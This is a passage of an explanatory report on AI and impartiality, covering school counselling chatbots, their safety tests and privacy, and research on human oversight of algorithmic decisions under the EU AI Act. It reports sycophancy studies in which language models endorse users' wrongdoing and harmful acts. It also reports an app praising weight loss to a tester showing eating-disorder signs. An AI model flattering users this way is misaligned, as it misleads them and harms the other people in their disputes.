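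A working group of Cnaf's ethics committee acknowledged in November 2025 that the agency would find it hard to avoid a debate about random checks. Selecting people by lottery would be impartial, but it would find fewer overpayments per inspection if the score works at all. Cnaf already makes some random checks, which could help test the score. If they found overpayments about as often among lone parents as among other claimants, a score that sent inspectors to lone parents far more often would be hard to justify.

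## Counselling: experiments on disclosure and reports from schools

Welfare software can assess people without their consent, but a counselling chatbot is useful only if people choose to confide in it. A student who is ashamed of something may find it easier to tell a machine, which won't look shocked, gossip with staff or take a friend's side. About three in ten teenagers use AI chatbots or apps for mental health support, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026). Shasta Scout's *‘I’m listening hard’* reports that they often do so without adults knowing.

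A student who feels unjudged can still get one-sided advice, however.

### Do people tell a computer more?

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people are less guarded when they think no human is listening. Adults aged 18 to 65 talked to an animated interviewer on a screen, which asked about topics such as sleep, nodded and offered sympathy. The researchers told some participants that AI controlled the interviewer, and others that a person in another room was watching and controlling it. What they told participants did not depend on who was really in control, so they could separate the effect of the belief from the quality of the conversation.

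Participants who thought they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, averaging 16.5 on a questionnaire compared with 18.6 for the others. They also made slightly less effort to present themselves well. Whether a computer or a person was really in control made no difference to either result. One participant who had heard about the observers said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

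The evidence has some weaknesses. The difference in self-presentation was only just statistically significant. The analysis included 154 of the 239 recruits, mainly because many others misidentified who controlled the interviewer. Excluding them may have skewed the sample, since people who doubt what researchers tell them may also be more guarded. The questionnaires measured how comfortable people felt, not how much they revealed. USC Today, the university's news service, reported that in a journal version of the research, led by Lucas, people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

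The effect is also much older than chatbots. Gratch and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclosed more on a computer than in traditional formats, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. They also describe a survey method in which people seal their written answers in an envelope, which makes them more honest even with an interviewer in the room. People don't think of an envelope as impartial. They seem to disclose more because no one reacts to the answer as they give it, so greater disclosure to a machine is weak evidence that they consider it fair.

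It is uncertain how far this applies to a teenager who types to a chatbot every week. One study that Gratch and colleagues cite found that people who talked repeatedly to an animated character became more concerned with making a good impression, while people who used a text-based system became less concerned. That is mildly encouraging for school chatbots, which mostly use text. But a school chatbot may alert an adult to what a student types, and a student who knows this is somewhat like the participants who thought somebody was listening.

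Language models can also produce judgmental answers. School Library Journal's *Teens, AI, and Mental Health* cites a Stanford University study whose title gives "expressing stigma" as one reason these models can't safely replace mental health providers.

### A chatbot that sides with the user

Chatbots can fail to be impartial by agreeing with the user too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, endorsed what a user had done. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models did so 47% more often than human advisers.

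The researchers then took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer. The models cleared the writer in 51% of these cases. Like the models, the forum's members had only the writer's account, so missing information can't explain the disagreement. The models also endorsed plainly harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, in 47% of the cases where they took a clear position.

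If two students fall out and each describes the quarrel to the same chatbot, it may tell both of them that they were right. It has treated the two students alike, but in each conversation it has favoured the one who was typing. A human counsellor can be partial too, but can call the other student in. A school could test for this before buying a chatbot by entering both sides of the same invented quarrels and checking whether the two sets of advice are compatible.

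Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments on how one-sided advice affects people. In the first, participants imagined being in one of the forum disputes and read an AI's reply, which either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a flattering or a critical chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The table compares people who got the flattering AI with those who got the critical one.

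| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain why people became less willing to apologise. A friendlier or more machine-like style made no difference to how right people thought they were, so making a chatbot sound more neutral probably wouldn't solve the problem.

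The second experiment doesn't show how a flattering chatbot compares with an impartial one, because the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is just as one-sided. Some of the difference may therefore come from people who felt scolded and became more apologetic. The first experiment is better in this respect because its critical replies followed the forum's reasoning. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, and the participants were adults with an average age in the late thirties. Teenagers might be more easily flattered, or more suspicious of an adult-made chatbot that agrees with everything.

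Participants described the flattering AI as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. They seem to have been largely unable to tell when an AI was biased in their favour, which is understandable because each person saw only the answer to their own account. A chatbot can therefore keep a reputation for objectivity even if it sides with nearly everyone. Asking students which chatbot they like is also a poor way for a school to choose one, since the more flattering one would probably win.

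A chatbot that agrees with a student can do harm even when nobody else is involved. Common Sense Media gives the example of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people feel driven to seek reassurance. In the usual treatment, patients go without reassurance until the anxiety passes, but a chatbot can keep providing it all night.

### What happens when a student uses Alongside

Alongside is an American app that schools buy for students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18). According to Common Sense Media, it reaches more than 100,000 students at about 200 schools in 19 states.

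A teacher usually introduces the app during a 20-minute class activity. Students can then chat about a problem with Kiwi, a cartoon llama, at any hour. When the conversation ends, Kiwi prompts them to practise a skill, according to *Should AI Chatbots Help Students With Their Mental Health?* (2025). The app also has short videos, a journal and a tool for setting goals. The chat closes if a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours, an unusual limit because companies in this business normally want people to stay.

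Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025), in *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, studied Alongside's chatbot in the first half of 2024, when it combined prewritten conversations with AI-generated text. The AI supplied sympathetic remarks, such as saying that it must be hard to feel so alone. Findings about sycophancy in general-purpose models such as ChatGPT may therefore not fully apply to this chatbot, although sympathetic remarks are where one would expect flattery.

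Cohen and colleagues describe what happened at that time when a student typed something worrying:

1. Software screened everything the student typed for signs of self-harm, suicidal or violent thoughts, abuse or harassment.
2. If it found any, the chatbot asked the student whether it had understood correctly.
3. If the student said no, a member of the company's clinical team read the chat within 24 hours.
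4. If the student said yes, the chatbot asked what was happening and how serious it was, gave the number of a crisis line and helped the student write a safety plan.
5. Meanwhile, school staff got an automatic email and text message, and could see the details on a dashboard.

The process is weakest where it relies on the student's own answer. A frightened teenager may well say no, and up to a day could then pass before a human looked at the chat. Shortening that delay would mean paying clinicians to review false alarms at night.

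Daniel Mollenkamp, a journalist at the education news site EdSurge, describes how Brittani Phillips, a counsellor at a school in Putnam County, Florida, responded to one alert. At about seven in the evening, she saw a "severe" alert for an eighth grader on her phone. She spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother to find out how much danger he was in, and she also called the police. The boy is now in ninth grade and greets her in the hall. Phillips believes the episode built trust with the family.

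This is one counsellor's account of one case that ended well. Alongside also asks students to fill in a questionnaire about their mental health. At another school, one of the five in Cohen and colleagues' study, more than 36% of students reported thoughts of self-harm. The school received the student's name after each such answer, and its counselling staff couldn't cope with the number. The school became reluctant to press students to complete later questionnaires.

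A second company, Sonar, gives AI a smaller role. Students text with trained human coaches, while the AI suggests replies and flags possible dangers. According to Common Sense Media, Sonar reaches more than 25,000 young people in nine states. A coach typically handles about 15 active conversations an hour, and sometimes 30 or more at busy times. Coaches under that pressure may start to approve the AI's suggestions without much thought, and students would then be getting a chatbot's advice that appears to have been written by a person.

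### Staff shortages or impartiality?

Schools seem to adopt these tools mainly because they don't have enough counsellors. Edutopia, an education website, reports that American schools averaged 376 students per counsellor in 2023–24, while the counsellors' professional association recommends 250. Phillips's school turned to Alongside when it was short of money and mental health staff. In *School Counselors Not Available?*, Jargon (2025) describes school districts that adopted Sonar's service for the same reason.

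Cohen and colleagues argue for Alongside on grounds of cost, access and stigma, not favouritism among counsellors. They note that many students hesitate to ask for help in person because they worry about what others will think, and that many want to deal with problems by themselves.

The belief that a machine doesn't judge may therefore be a better explanation of why students use chatbots than of why schools buy them. But chatbots are also free to students and available at midnight, which could explain their use too. Sonar says 77% of the young people on its service use it late at night or early in the morning. These users text with humans, so they can't be doing it to avoid people altogether.

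The staffing argument is also limited, because an app that finds more students in danger creates more work for counsellors who were already too few. If a counsellor's 376 students all filled in the questionnaire and 36% reported thoughts of self-harm, the counsellor would have 135 students to follow up. Finding these students is valuable only if the school can do something for them. This matters to a district that can afford either an app or part of a counsellor's salary, but not both.

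### Do the apps help, and are they safe?

Cohen and colleagues' study is the main peer-reviewed evidence on whether Alongside helps students. The researchers measured distress on a scale from 0 to 40. Among the 43 students who answered the questionnaire again after a month, the average fell from 14.3 to 12.4. Among the 85 who answered after three months, it fell from 14.7 to 14.1, which could easily be chance. Of those 85, ten became much less distressed and nine much more distressed. Hopelessness also fell after three months, but depression, anxiety and loneliness did not clearly change.

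Students who were highly distressed at the start improved more, from 21.0 to 17.7 over three months. They may have improved even if nothing had helped them, because students who fill in a questionnaire during an unusually bad week tend to score better the next time. The study had no comparison group to show whether the improvement was larger than this effect alone would produce. Without one, the study could also have missed a benefit, because the three-month questionnaire coincided with exams, which may have made everyone more anxious.

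Most students hardly used the app. Of the 1,114 who agreed to share their data and completed the first questionnaire, 301 finished a chat after the introductory session. Such low use limits how much Kiwi could have helped or harmed students.

Alongside collected the data for this study, and one author, Elsa Friis, is the company's director of product and clinical care, so Common Sense Media is too generous in calling the study independent evidence. The company still deserves some credit, since the researchers registered their main analyses in advance and published disappointing results. Other claims come only from the companies. Alongside's annual report on what students discuss is not peer reviewed. Sonar says that its partner schools had a third fewer referrals to clinicians and a quarter fewer disciplinary incidents, but no peer-reviewed study has tested its service. A fall in referrals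 is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that fewer students needed a clinician or that coaches failed to refer some who did.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab tested how safe such apps are. Between January and April 2026 their researchers posed as young people aged 8 to 15 and exchanged more than 3,100 messages with five apps, and psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts. The researchers brought up everyday worries as well as 13 conditions, including depression, eating disorders and psychosis. (Makers of some of the technologies that Common Sense Media evaluates help to fund its institute, though it says they have no influence on the results.)

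The two school services did far better than the publicly available apps. When the researchers simulated a crisis in Alongside or Sonar, a person contacted the test account's guardian and the school within 15 minutes. The assessment rated Sonar's risk as minimal and Alongside's as low. But Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counsellor with a hundred alerts to read would naturally leave that one until last. Alongside also didn't consistently alert schools to signs of an eating disorder, though the company said it had since improved how it handles them (Prothero, 2026, *Mental Health Apps for Students Are Growing*).

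Alongside also gave the 8-year-old, the 11-year-old and the 15-year-old answers at the same seventh-grade reading level, so an 8-year-old in distress may not have understood them.

Wysa, an app with more than 6 million users, got the worst rating, "unacceptable". When a tester who had shown several signs of an eating disorder mentioned losing weight, Wysa celebrated it as a milestone. It also dropped the subject of self-harm if the user tapped a button saying that it had misunderstood. Alongside asks a similar question, but had a clinician check when a student said no. Wysa's chief executive denied that the app is unsafe and told Prothero that the researchers had tested its free app for adults, not its separate product for young people. That objection is fair for schools but less persuasive for the free app, which lets 13-year-olds in and doesn't ask their age.

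In the assessment, the school services did better largely because adults were there to act on what the software detected. Common Sense Media says the services' underlying technology is no better. The results therefore support pairing the software with adults who can respond, but they are not evidence that a chatbot can replace a counsellor. They mostly concern safety, so they provide little evidence about whether the advice is fair to a student's friends, parents or teachers.

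In a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, users of another chatbot, TheraBot, improved much more than people on a waiting list. In a different study, however, users of ELIZA, a simple, decades-old conversation program, improved more than users of a purpose-built chatbot. Much of the benefit may come from having somewhere to put one's thoughts in order. Common Sense Media notes that only five of the 35 studies in a 2025 review focused on children or adolescents.

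### Privacy and alerts

People confide in a computer partly because they think nobody is listening. That belief may be wrong with a school chatbot, which is safe partly because someone may be monitoring the chats. Alongside tells students that their chats are confidential unless they reveal a risk of serious harm, abuse or harassment. Phillips also tells her students that confidentiality has limits.

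Human counsellors make the same kind of promise with the same kind of exception, but they can ask a few more questions before deciding to call home, while software applies its rule to every sentence a student types. A sensitive rule will expose some students who were exaggerating or quoting a song. Students who have seen this happen to a friend may stop confiding in the chatbot, leaving the software with less to detect. Nobody can tell from the number of alerts how many students have stopped. A company could study this by randomly assigning classes to get a more or less prominent explanation of the alert rule, then comparing what students disclose.

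Alongside limits what it shares with counsellors. In the assessment, the chatbot told a student in crisis that the counsellor would see the answers to its safety questions but not the earlier conversation, and it let the student add a message. This seems a sensible compromise, though the counsellor may find the answers harder to interpret without the earlier conversation.

The risk is greatest for lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender students. Some states require school staff to tell parents if a student discloses their sexual or gender identity, so a chatbot that passes this on to a counsellor could expose the student at home. Common Sense Media suggests that school apps in those states should probably avoid the subject for now. That would be a real loss, because in Cohen and colleagues' study these students' distress fell more than other students' over three months. (Only 15 of them answered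 the later questionnaire, so the finding is tentative.)

All five schools in the study let parents opt their children out of the app, and none did. Many parents probably never read the letter, though it is possible that they all approved. Privacy International's *AI counselors used in schools raise concerns* objects that these systems are not subject to the same privacy rules as human therapists. Alongside and Sonar do follow the federal laws on student records and on the data of children under 13, according to Common Sense Media, which rated their handling of data much better than Wysa's.

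### Laws on AI counselling

The most direct rule for schools is Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, which took effect in July 2025. It prohibits public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a school counsellor, psychologist or social worker, and bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care.

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that covers therapy more generally. Licensed professionals may use AI for support work such as scheduling and notes, but an AI system may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. Each violation can be fined up to $10,000. Common Sense Media's assessment still listed both states in May 2026, along with California, among those that restrict how companies present chatbots as mental health professionals. It found no US framework that required companies to show that such an app is safe or effective before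 people use it.

Much depends on what counts as therapy. Alongside and Sonar both say they don't provide it, and Sonar operates in Illinois. A chatbot that teaches a breathing exercise to a student nervous about a test is probably not a therapist, but the same exercise might be part of treatment for a student who has panic attacks. Nevada's rule is harder to avoid by changing a label, because it depends on the duties school staff perform. A school could still argue that an app that teaches coping skills and passes serious cases to a counsellor helps with the counsellor's duties rather than performing them.

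These laws require a qualified human, but they don't require anyone to show that a chatbot's advice is balanced. A company with a sycophantic app could comply just by not calling it a therapist.

A ban in schools also leaves students free to use general-purpose chatbots at home. Common Sense Media (2025) judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health because they often failed to recognise the conditions students described. If a school drops a supervised app without hiring anyone, some students will probably turn to one of these chatbots, and the school's counsellor won't get an alert.

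## Studies of oversight: does belief in impartiality weaken supervision?

The school apps with the best safety ratings relied on adults to act on what the software detected, and courts that use risk scores rely on a judge to catch mistakes. If a machine seems incapable of favouritism, supervisors may check it less carefully, and the people it treats unfairly may be slower to object. If so, the belief that encourages institutions to adopt AI also weakens their supervision of it.

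This argument has several steps, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Step | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People see less prejudice in a system than in an official | Repeated experiments | Strong |
| Unequal results therefore look less suspect and cause less anger | Repeated experiments, mostly about hiring | Fairly strong |
| People complain and sue less | Opinions about imagined cases | Weak |
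| Overseers check less | Experiments on how people use advice, with mixed results | Weak |
| Faults last longer | A few scandals | Very weak |

### The outrage deficit

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of how people react when a machine discriminates. In most, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced the problem to the first screening of applications, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm systematically gave women lower ratings.

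The table shows average ratings from 0 to 100 in three of the studies.

| | Algorithm | Human | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It discriminated against women (230 people) | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
| It was objective (same people) | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| Prejudice motivated it (same people) | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| Outrage at the discrimination (770 people) | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| The company is liable for intentional discrimination (225 men) | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

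Participants rated the algorithm as twice as objective as the human, although they had just read that it marked women down. This is less contradictory than it seems, because the study measured objectivity by whether the decision-maker relied on facts and data and ignored personal opinions, which a system can do even with biased data.

Participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than a person who did the same thing, but not free of prejudice, since they gave it 54 out of 100.

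This difference in perceived motive seems to explain the outrage deficit, the finding that discrimination angers people less when an algorithm causes it than when a person does. Once Bigman and colleagues took perceived prejudice into account, the gap in outrage disappeared. This analysis can't prove what caused the gap, so they also ran a study that varied what participants knew about the algorithm's designers. In that study, 783 people read about a biased recruiter at Amazon and rated their outrage from 1 to 7.

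| Who discriminated | Outrage |
|---|---|
| A human | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known as hostile to women | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing said about its designers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company run by women, with equal pay | 4.96 |

When participants knew that the designers were sexist, they were as angry as they were at a human. The women in the story lost the same jobs in every version, so an agency that advertises its fair-minded developers may win more tolerance for a harmful system. (Participants may also have just transferred their general dislike of the sexist company to its product.)

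Perceived motive explains only part of the outrage deficit. In another study, half the participants read that the algorithm was "just like a human being" and formed its own tastes, while the rest read that it was a calculating tool. Those who read the humanlike description thought the algorithm was more prejudiced (60 versus 46), but the two groups were equally outraged. Bigman and colleagues suggest that people more readily forgive a machine that seems human. If that is right, some of the outrage deficit could persist for chatbots even when users think they have opinions.

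The outrage deficit is fairly well established but not large. The first 240 people in the main study showed no statistically significant difference, and the researchers then recruited more until they had about 800. Adding participants in this way can produce false positives. However, five further experiments found the same pattern, including two about race and one about age. The effects ranged from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest is probably the best guide to the general public, because it came from a sample of about 1,500 people that roughly represented the British population.

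Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, those who considered themselves more knowledgeable about AI showed a larger outrage deficit. This is worrying because agencies tend to choose technically confident people to supervise software.

### Does less anger mean fewer complaints?

The Norwegian workers were less outraged by the algorithm, but they were not significantly less worried about the discrimination or less inclined to want an apology, an internal audit or a replacement for the decision-maker. Of these responses, an audit matters most for supervision. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

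The companies in these studies didn't clearly escape blame either. In one study, before participants heard of any discrimination, they were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person (24 points versus 11). After they heard of it, the figures were 65 and 60, which is not a reliable difference. Discrimination by the algorithm added less anger than discrimination by a person, but participants were already angrier at the company that used the algorithm. A welfare agency that expects software to protect its reputation could therefore be disappointed.

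When participants instead judged two companies side by side, they blamed the one with the biased algorithm slightly less (54, compared with 60 for the other company). They also gave less praise to a company whose algorithm had improved the position of women (42, compared with 51 when a human had done so). An institution that successfully uses AI to reduce bias may get less credit than it deserves.

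The result on legal liability is larger but harder to interpret. The men in that study read about a lawsuit for intentional discrimination, which requires proof of prejudice. Someone who doubts that an algorithm has intentions should rate the company as less liable, so the men's answers may reflect the law rather than leniency. American law also lets people challenge some hiring practices that harm one group without good reason, whatever the employer intended, and the study didn't ask about such claims. People do go to court over algorithms, as in the lawsuit job applicants have brought against Workday over its screening software.

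Bystanders may also react differently from the people harmed. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women, while the reduction among women was smaller and only borderline significant. But Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that members of stigmatised groups also saw algorithms as less biased than humans. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026), in *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, note that earlier research suggests people from legally protected groups sometimes don't respond negatively to an algorithm that discriminates.

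Bonezzi and Ostinelli's explanation is that people think an algorithm applies its rules regardless of whom it is judging. Newman's participants considered algorithms unfair because of a very similar belief, that a machine ignores what is particular about a person. The same belief could therefore count against a machine when people judge how it treats an individual, but in its favour when they judge how it treats a group.

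Belief in impartiality could also make inequality look deserved. Someone who is sure a score is unbiased and sees that lone parents get worse scores may conclude that lone parents are less honest. Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that the belief in equal treatment led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against potentially discriminatory results. Bigman and colleagues found no such effect on stereotypes when they asked people whether men are statistically better at maths. Average agreement was about 20 out of 100 whether a human or an algorithm had discriminated. This result only slightly weakens Bonezzi and Ostinelli's conclusion about stereotypes because it comes from a single exploratory question.

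These are all opinions about invented cases, and a count of real complaints could look different. Even a real drop in complaints might not hide a fault. Suppose a system wrongs 1,000 people and 5% of them would normally complain. If belief in the system's impartiality deters a fifth of those, the agency gets 40 complaints rather than 50, which is still enough to reveal the fault if someone reads them together. Robodebt drew many complaints, but it continued because the department treated each successful challenge as an isolated case.

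### Do overseers defer to the machine?

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats automation bias (following a system's output too readily) and algorithm aversion (not following it readily enough) as opposite ways for a person to make a useful system worse. A course that warns officials about automation bias could therefore lead some of them to reject sound recommendations.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They gave people advice and warning signs that it might be wrong, and varied whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. People did not defer more to the algorithm in any of the experiments. This counts against the idea that people give a machine special deference, but it doesn't show that they checked the advice properly, since they may have trusted both advisers too much.

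Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following a system's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, where the participants were civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have been more careful than the general public, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

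In Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019), lay people recruited online read short profiles of defendants and predicted how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again. Seeing a risk score made their predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. They were also bad at judging the accuracy of both the score and their own predictions. The score tended to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white ones, so its influence differed by race even where its own predictions were not at fault.

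A later experiment by Green and Chen, with 2,140 lay participants, tested whether a score also changes how much people care about risk. In an imagined bail hearing, seeing the score made participants react more strongly to risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In an imagined government loan programme, it made them more cautious, and they gave out 8.3% less aid. Checking only the score's accuracy would not reveal this effect.

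Professionals can also oversee AI poorly. In 2025 Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated by gender as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

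Trust in the machine is only one possible reason why reviewers miss discrimination. Discrimination between groups is very hard to see for someone reviewing one case at a time. Even a sceptical investigator in Amsterdam could not tell from one woman's file that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men.

It is a reasonable guess that overseers check less because they think a system is impartial, but none of this shows it. They may instead check less because they think the system is accurate, are short of time, or want to put some of the blame for mistakes on it. The claim still needs a direct test. An agency could tell half its caseworkers that an audit had found the system unbiased, plant the same errors in everyone's files and count how many each half caught.

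Whether faults last longer as a result is even less certain. Robodebt ran for about four years, but some prejudiced officials have stayed in their jobs for whole careers, and nobody has compared the two systematically. Software may be easier to correct than people once someone checks, because an auditor can rerun old cases and a developer can change the formula for everyone at once. Bigman and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the lower outrage, and if they are right, the lower outrage would be partly justified.

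### Green's case against relying on oversight

Lawmakers often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a human to supervise it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that most people can't do what the policies ask. The requirement then does harm by making a flawed system look acceptable, so a government can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject. When the tool fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to notice.

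IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint from Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, who says too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting a system. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Albania's promise that people will make the final decisions in procurement would not meet this standard without some evidence that those people will catch bad recommendations.

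The best reply to Green is that some overseers do catch errors, particularly when they know things the system doesn't. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied a child maltreatment hotline where call workers saw a risk score for each report. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow these than correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller and could read the family's records, so a badly wrong score would often have looked odd. (A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have displayed, so the result doesn't show how well workers judged the actual danger to a child.)

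*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a risk score, describes related research from Pennsylvania. Call screeners there looked at the whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations, which made the gap between Black and white children smaller than the algorithm's recommendations would have produced. *Ghosting the Machine* also warns that people can follow an algorithm selectively, to the disadvantage of groups that already face discrimination. Discretion had the opposite effect in Kentucky, where the judges' overrides widened a racial gap.

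Green and Chen's participants had only a short profile of each defendant, so they had little or nothing to add to the score. A person who has the same facts as a good formula but combines them less consistently will usually make its predictions worse by adjusting them. A call worker who has just listened to a frightened neighbour is much better placed to correct a score, because the worker has information it may lack. Oversight therefore seems worth paying for where the reviewer meets the person or can make enquiries, and of little value where the reviewer only rereads the same record. Robodebt removed the useful kind of review, in which an officer could have phoned an employer.

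Even a well-informed reviewer will mostly catch mistakes in individual cases rather than problems that affect a whole group. The Pennsylvania screeners apparently adjusted for a group-level problem too, but they had some idea of the algorithm's limitations. An agency can't expect the same from staff who have never seen the algorithm's error rates.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act tries to deal with automation bias directly. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in education, public benefits, asylum and criminal justice.

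The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

A provider could try to meet the requirement to enable awareness with a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this isn't enough, because Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. A provider that never checks whether its warning changes anything can't know whether oversight is effective. The warnings Wisconsin attached to COMPAS had the same weakness, since judges were told to be cautious but not how cautious.

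The article also puts most of the duty on the developer, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Tiredness, workload, training and accountability all affect it. A developer can design a clearer screen, but the agency decides how many cases each official must handle. Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier think it is plausible to read this as a duty to address automation bias too, although Article 26 doesn't mention it.

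For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. These are among the settings where a false match does the most harm and the person matched has the least power to object.

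### Enforcing a rule about attention

A regulator will rarely be able to prove automation bias from a single decision, because a careful official might have agreed with the system anyway. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that courts would have to rely on experts who review the working conditions and the records. Time stamps could show, for example, that an official approved 200 recommendations in an hour, an average of 18 seconds each, which experts are unlikely to consider a review.

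Another difficulty is that people disagree about what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise. An overseer might still reasonably consider the result fair, since the difference is one person. Accepting the list could therefore be automation bias or a sensible judgment about a small sample.

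A provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a welfare agency may face a lighter penalty than its supplier.

Providers can also argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and so is exempt from these rules. They make that assessment themselves before the product goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a tool meant only to support a human decision can still determine it if the human defers too much. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, which limits its use for risk scores.

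None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, such as benefits, education and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| New systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
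| Systems already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits office could therefore introduce a risk score in 2027, leave its design unchanged and have until August 2030 to comply. The same regulation weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and must now take measures to help them develop it.

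In the meantime, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation offers some protection by restricting decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Having a person approve the final decision doesn't necessarily change that. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an agency could comply fully with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions in the legal sense.

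### Measures that don't depend on vigilance

An agency can set up supervision that reveals faults even if every official trusts the system. The simplest way is to regularly publish, for each group, how many people the system flagged, how many of those flags were wrong, and how many real problems it missed. To get the last figure, the agency has to check a random sample of people the system did not flag. Amsterdam's figures showed that a system can look fair on one measure and unfair on another, so the agency should publish several measures and decide in advance how large a gap between groups will lead it to suspend the system.

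Agencies sometimes say they can't measure bias by ethnicity or disability because they aren't allowed to hold the data. That excuse is now weaker in the EU because the 2026 regulation lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Providers of these systems already had this permission.

An agency could measure how much a score influences officials by having a random sample of cases decided again. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 finished cases to a second official who doesn't know the original decision, and shows the score to only half of these officials. If they disagree with the original decision in 5% of cases when they see the score, and in 20% when they don't, the score accounts for much of the agreement. Somebody still has to investigate the disputed cases to find out which decision was right.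 But if most of them involve lone parents, the agency knows to examine how it decides lone parents' cases. Officials would have to make 1,000 extra decisions, some of which will correct a mistake.

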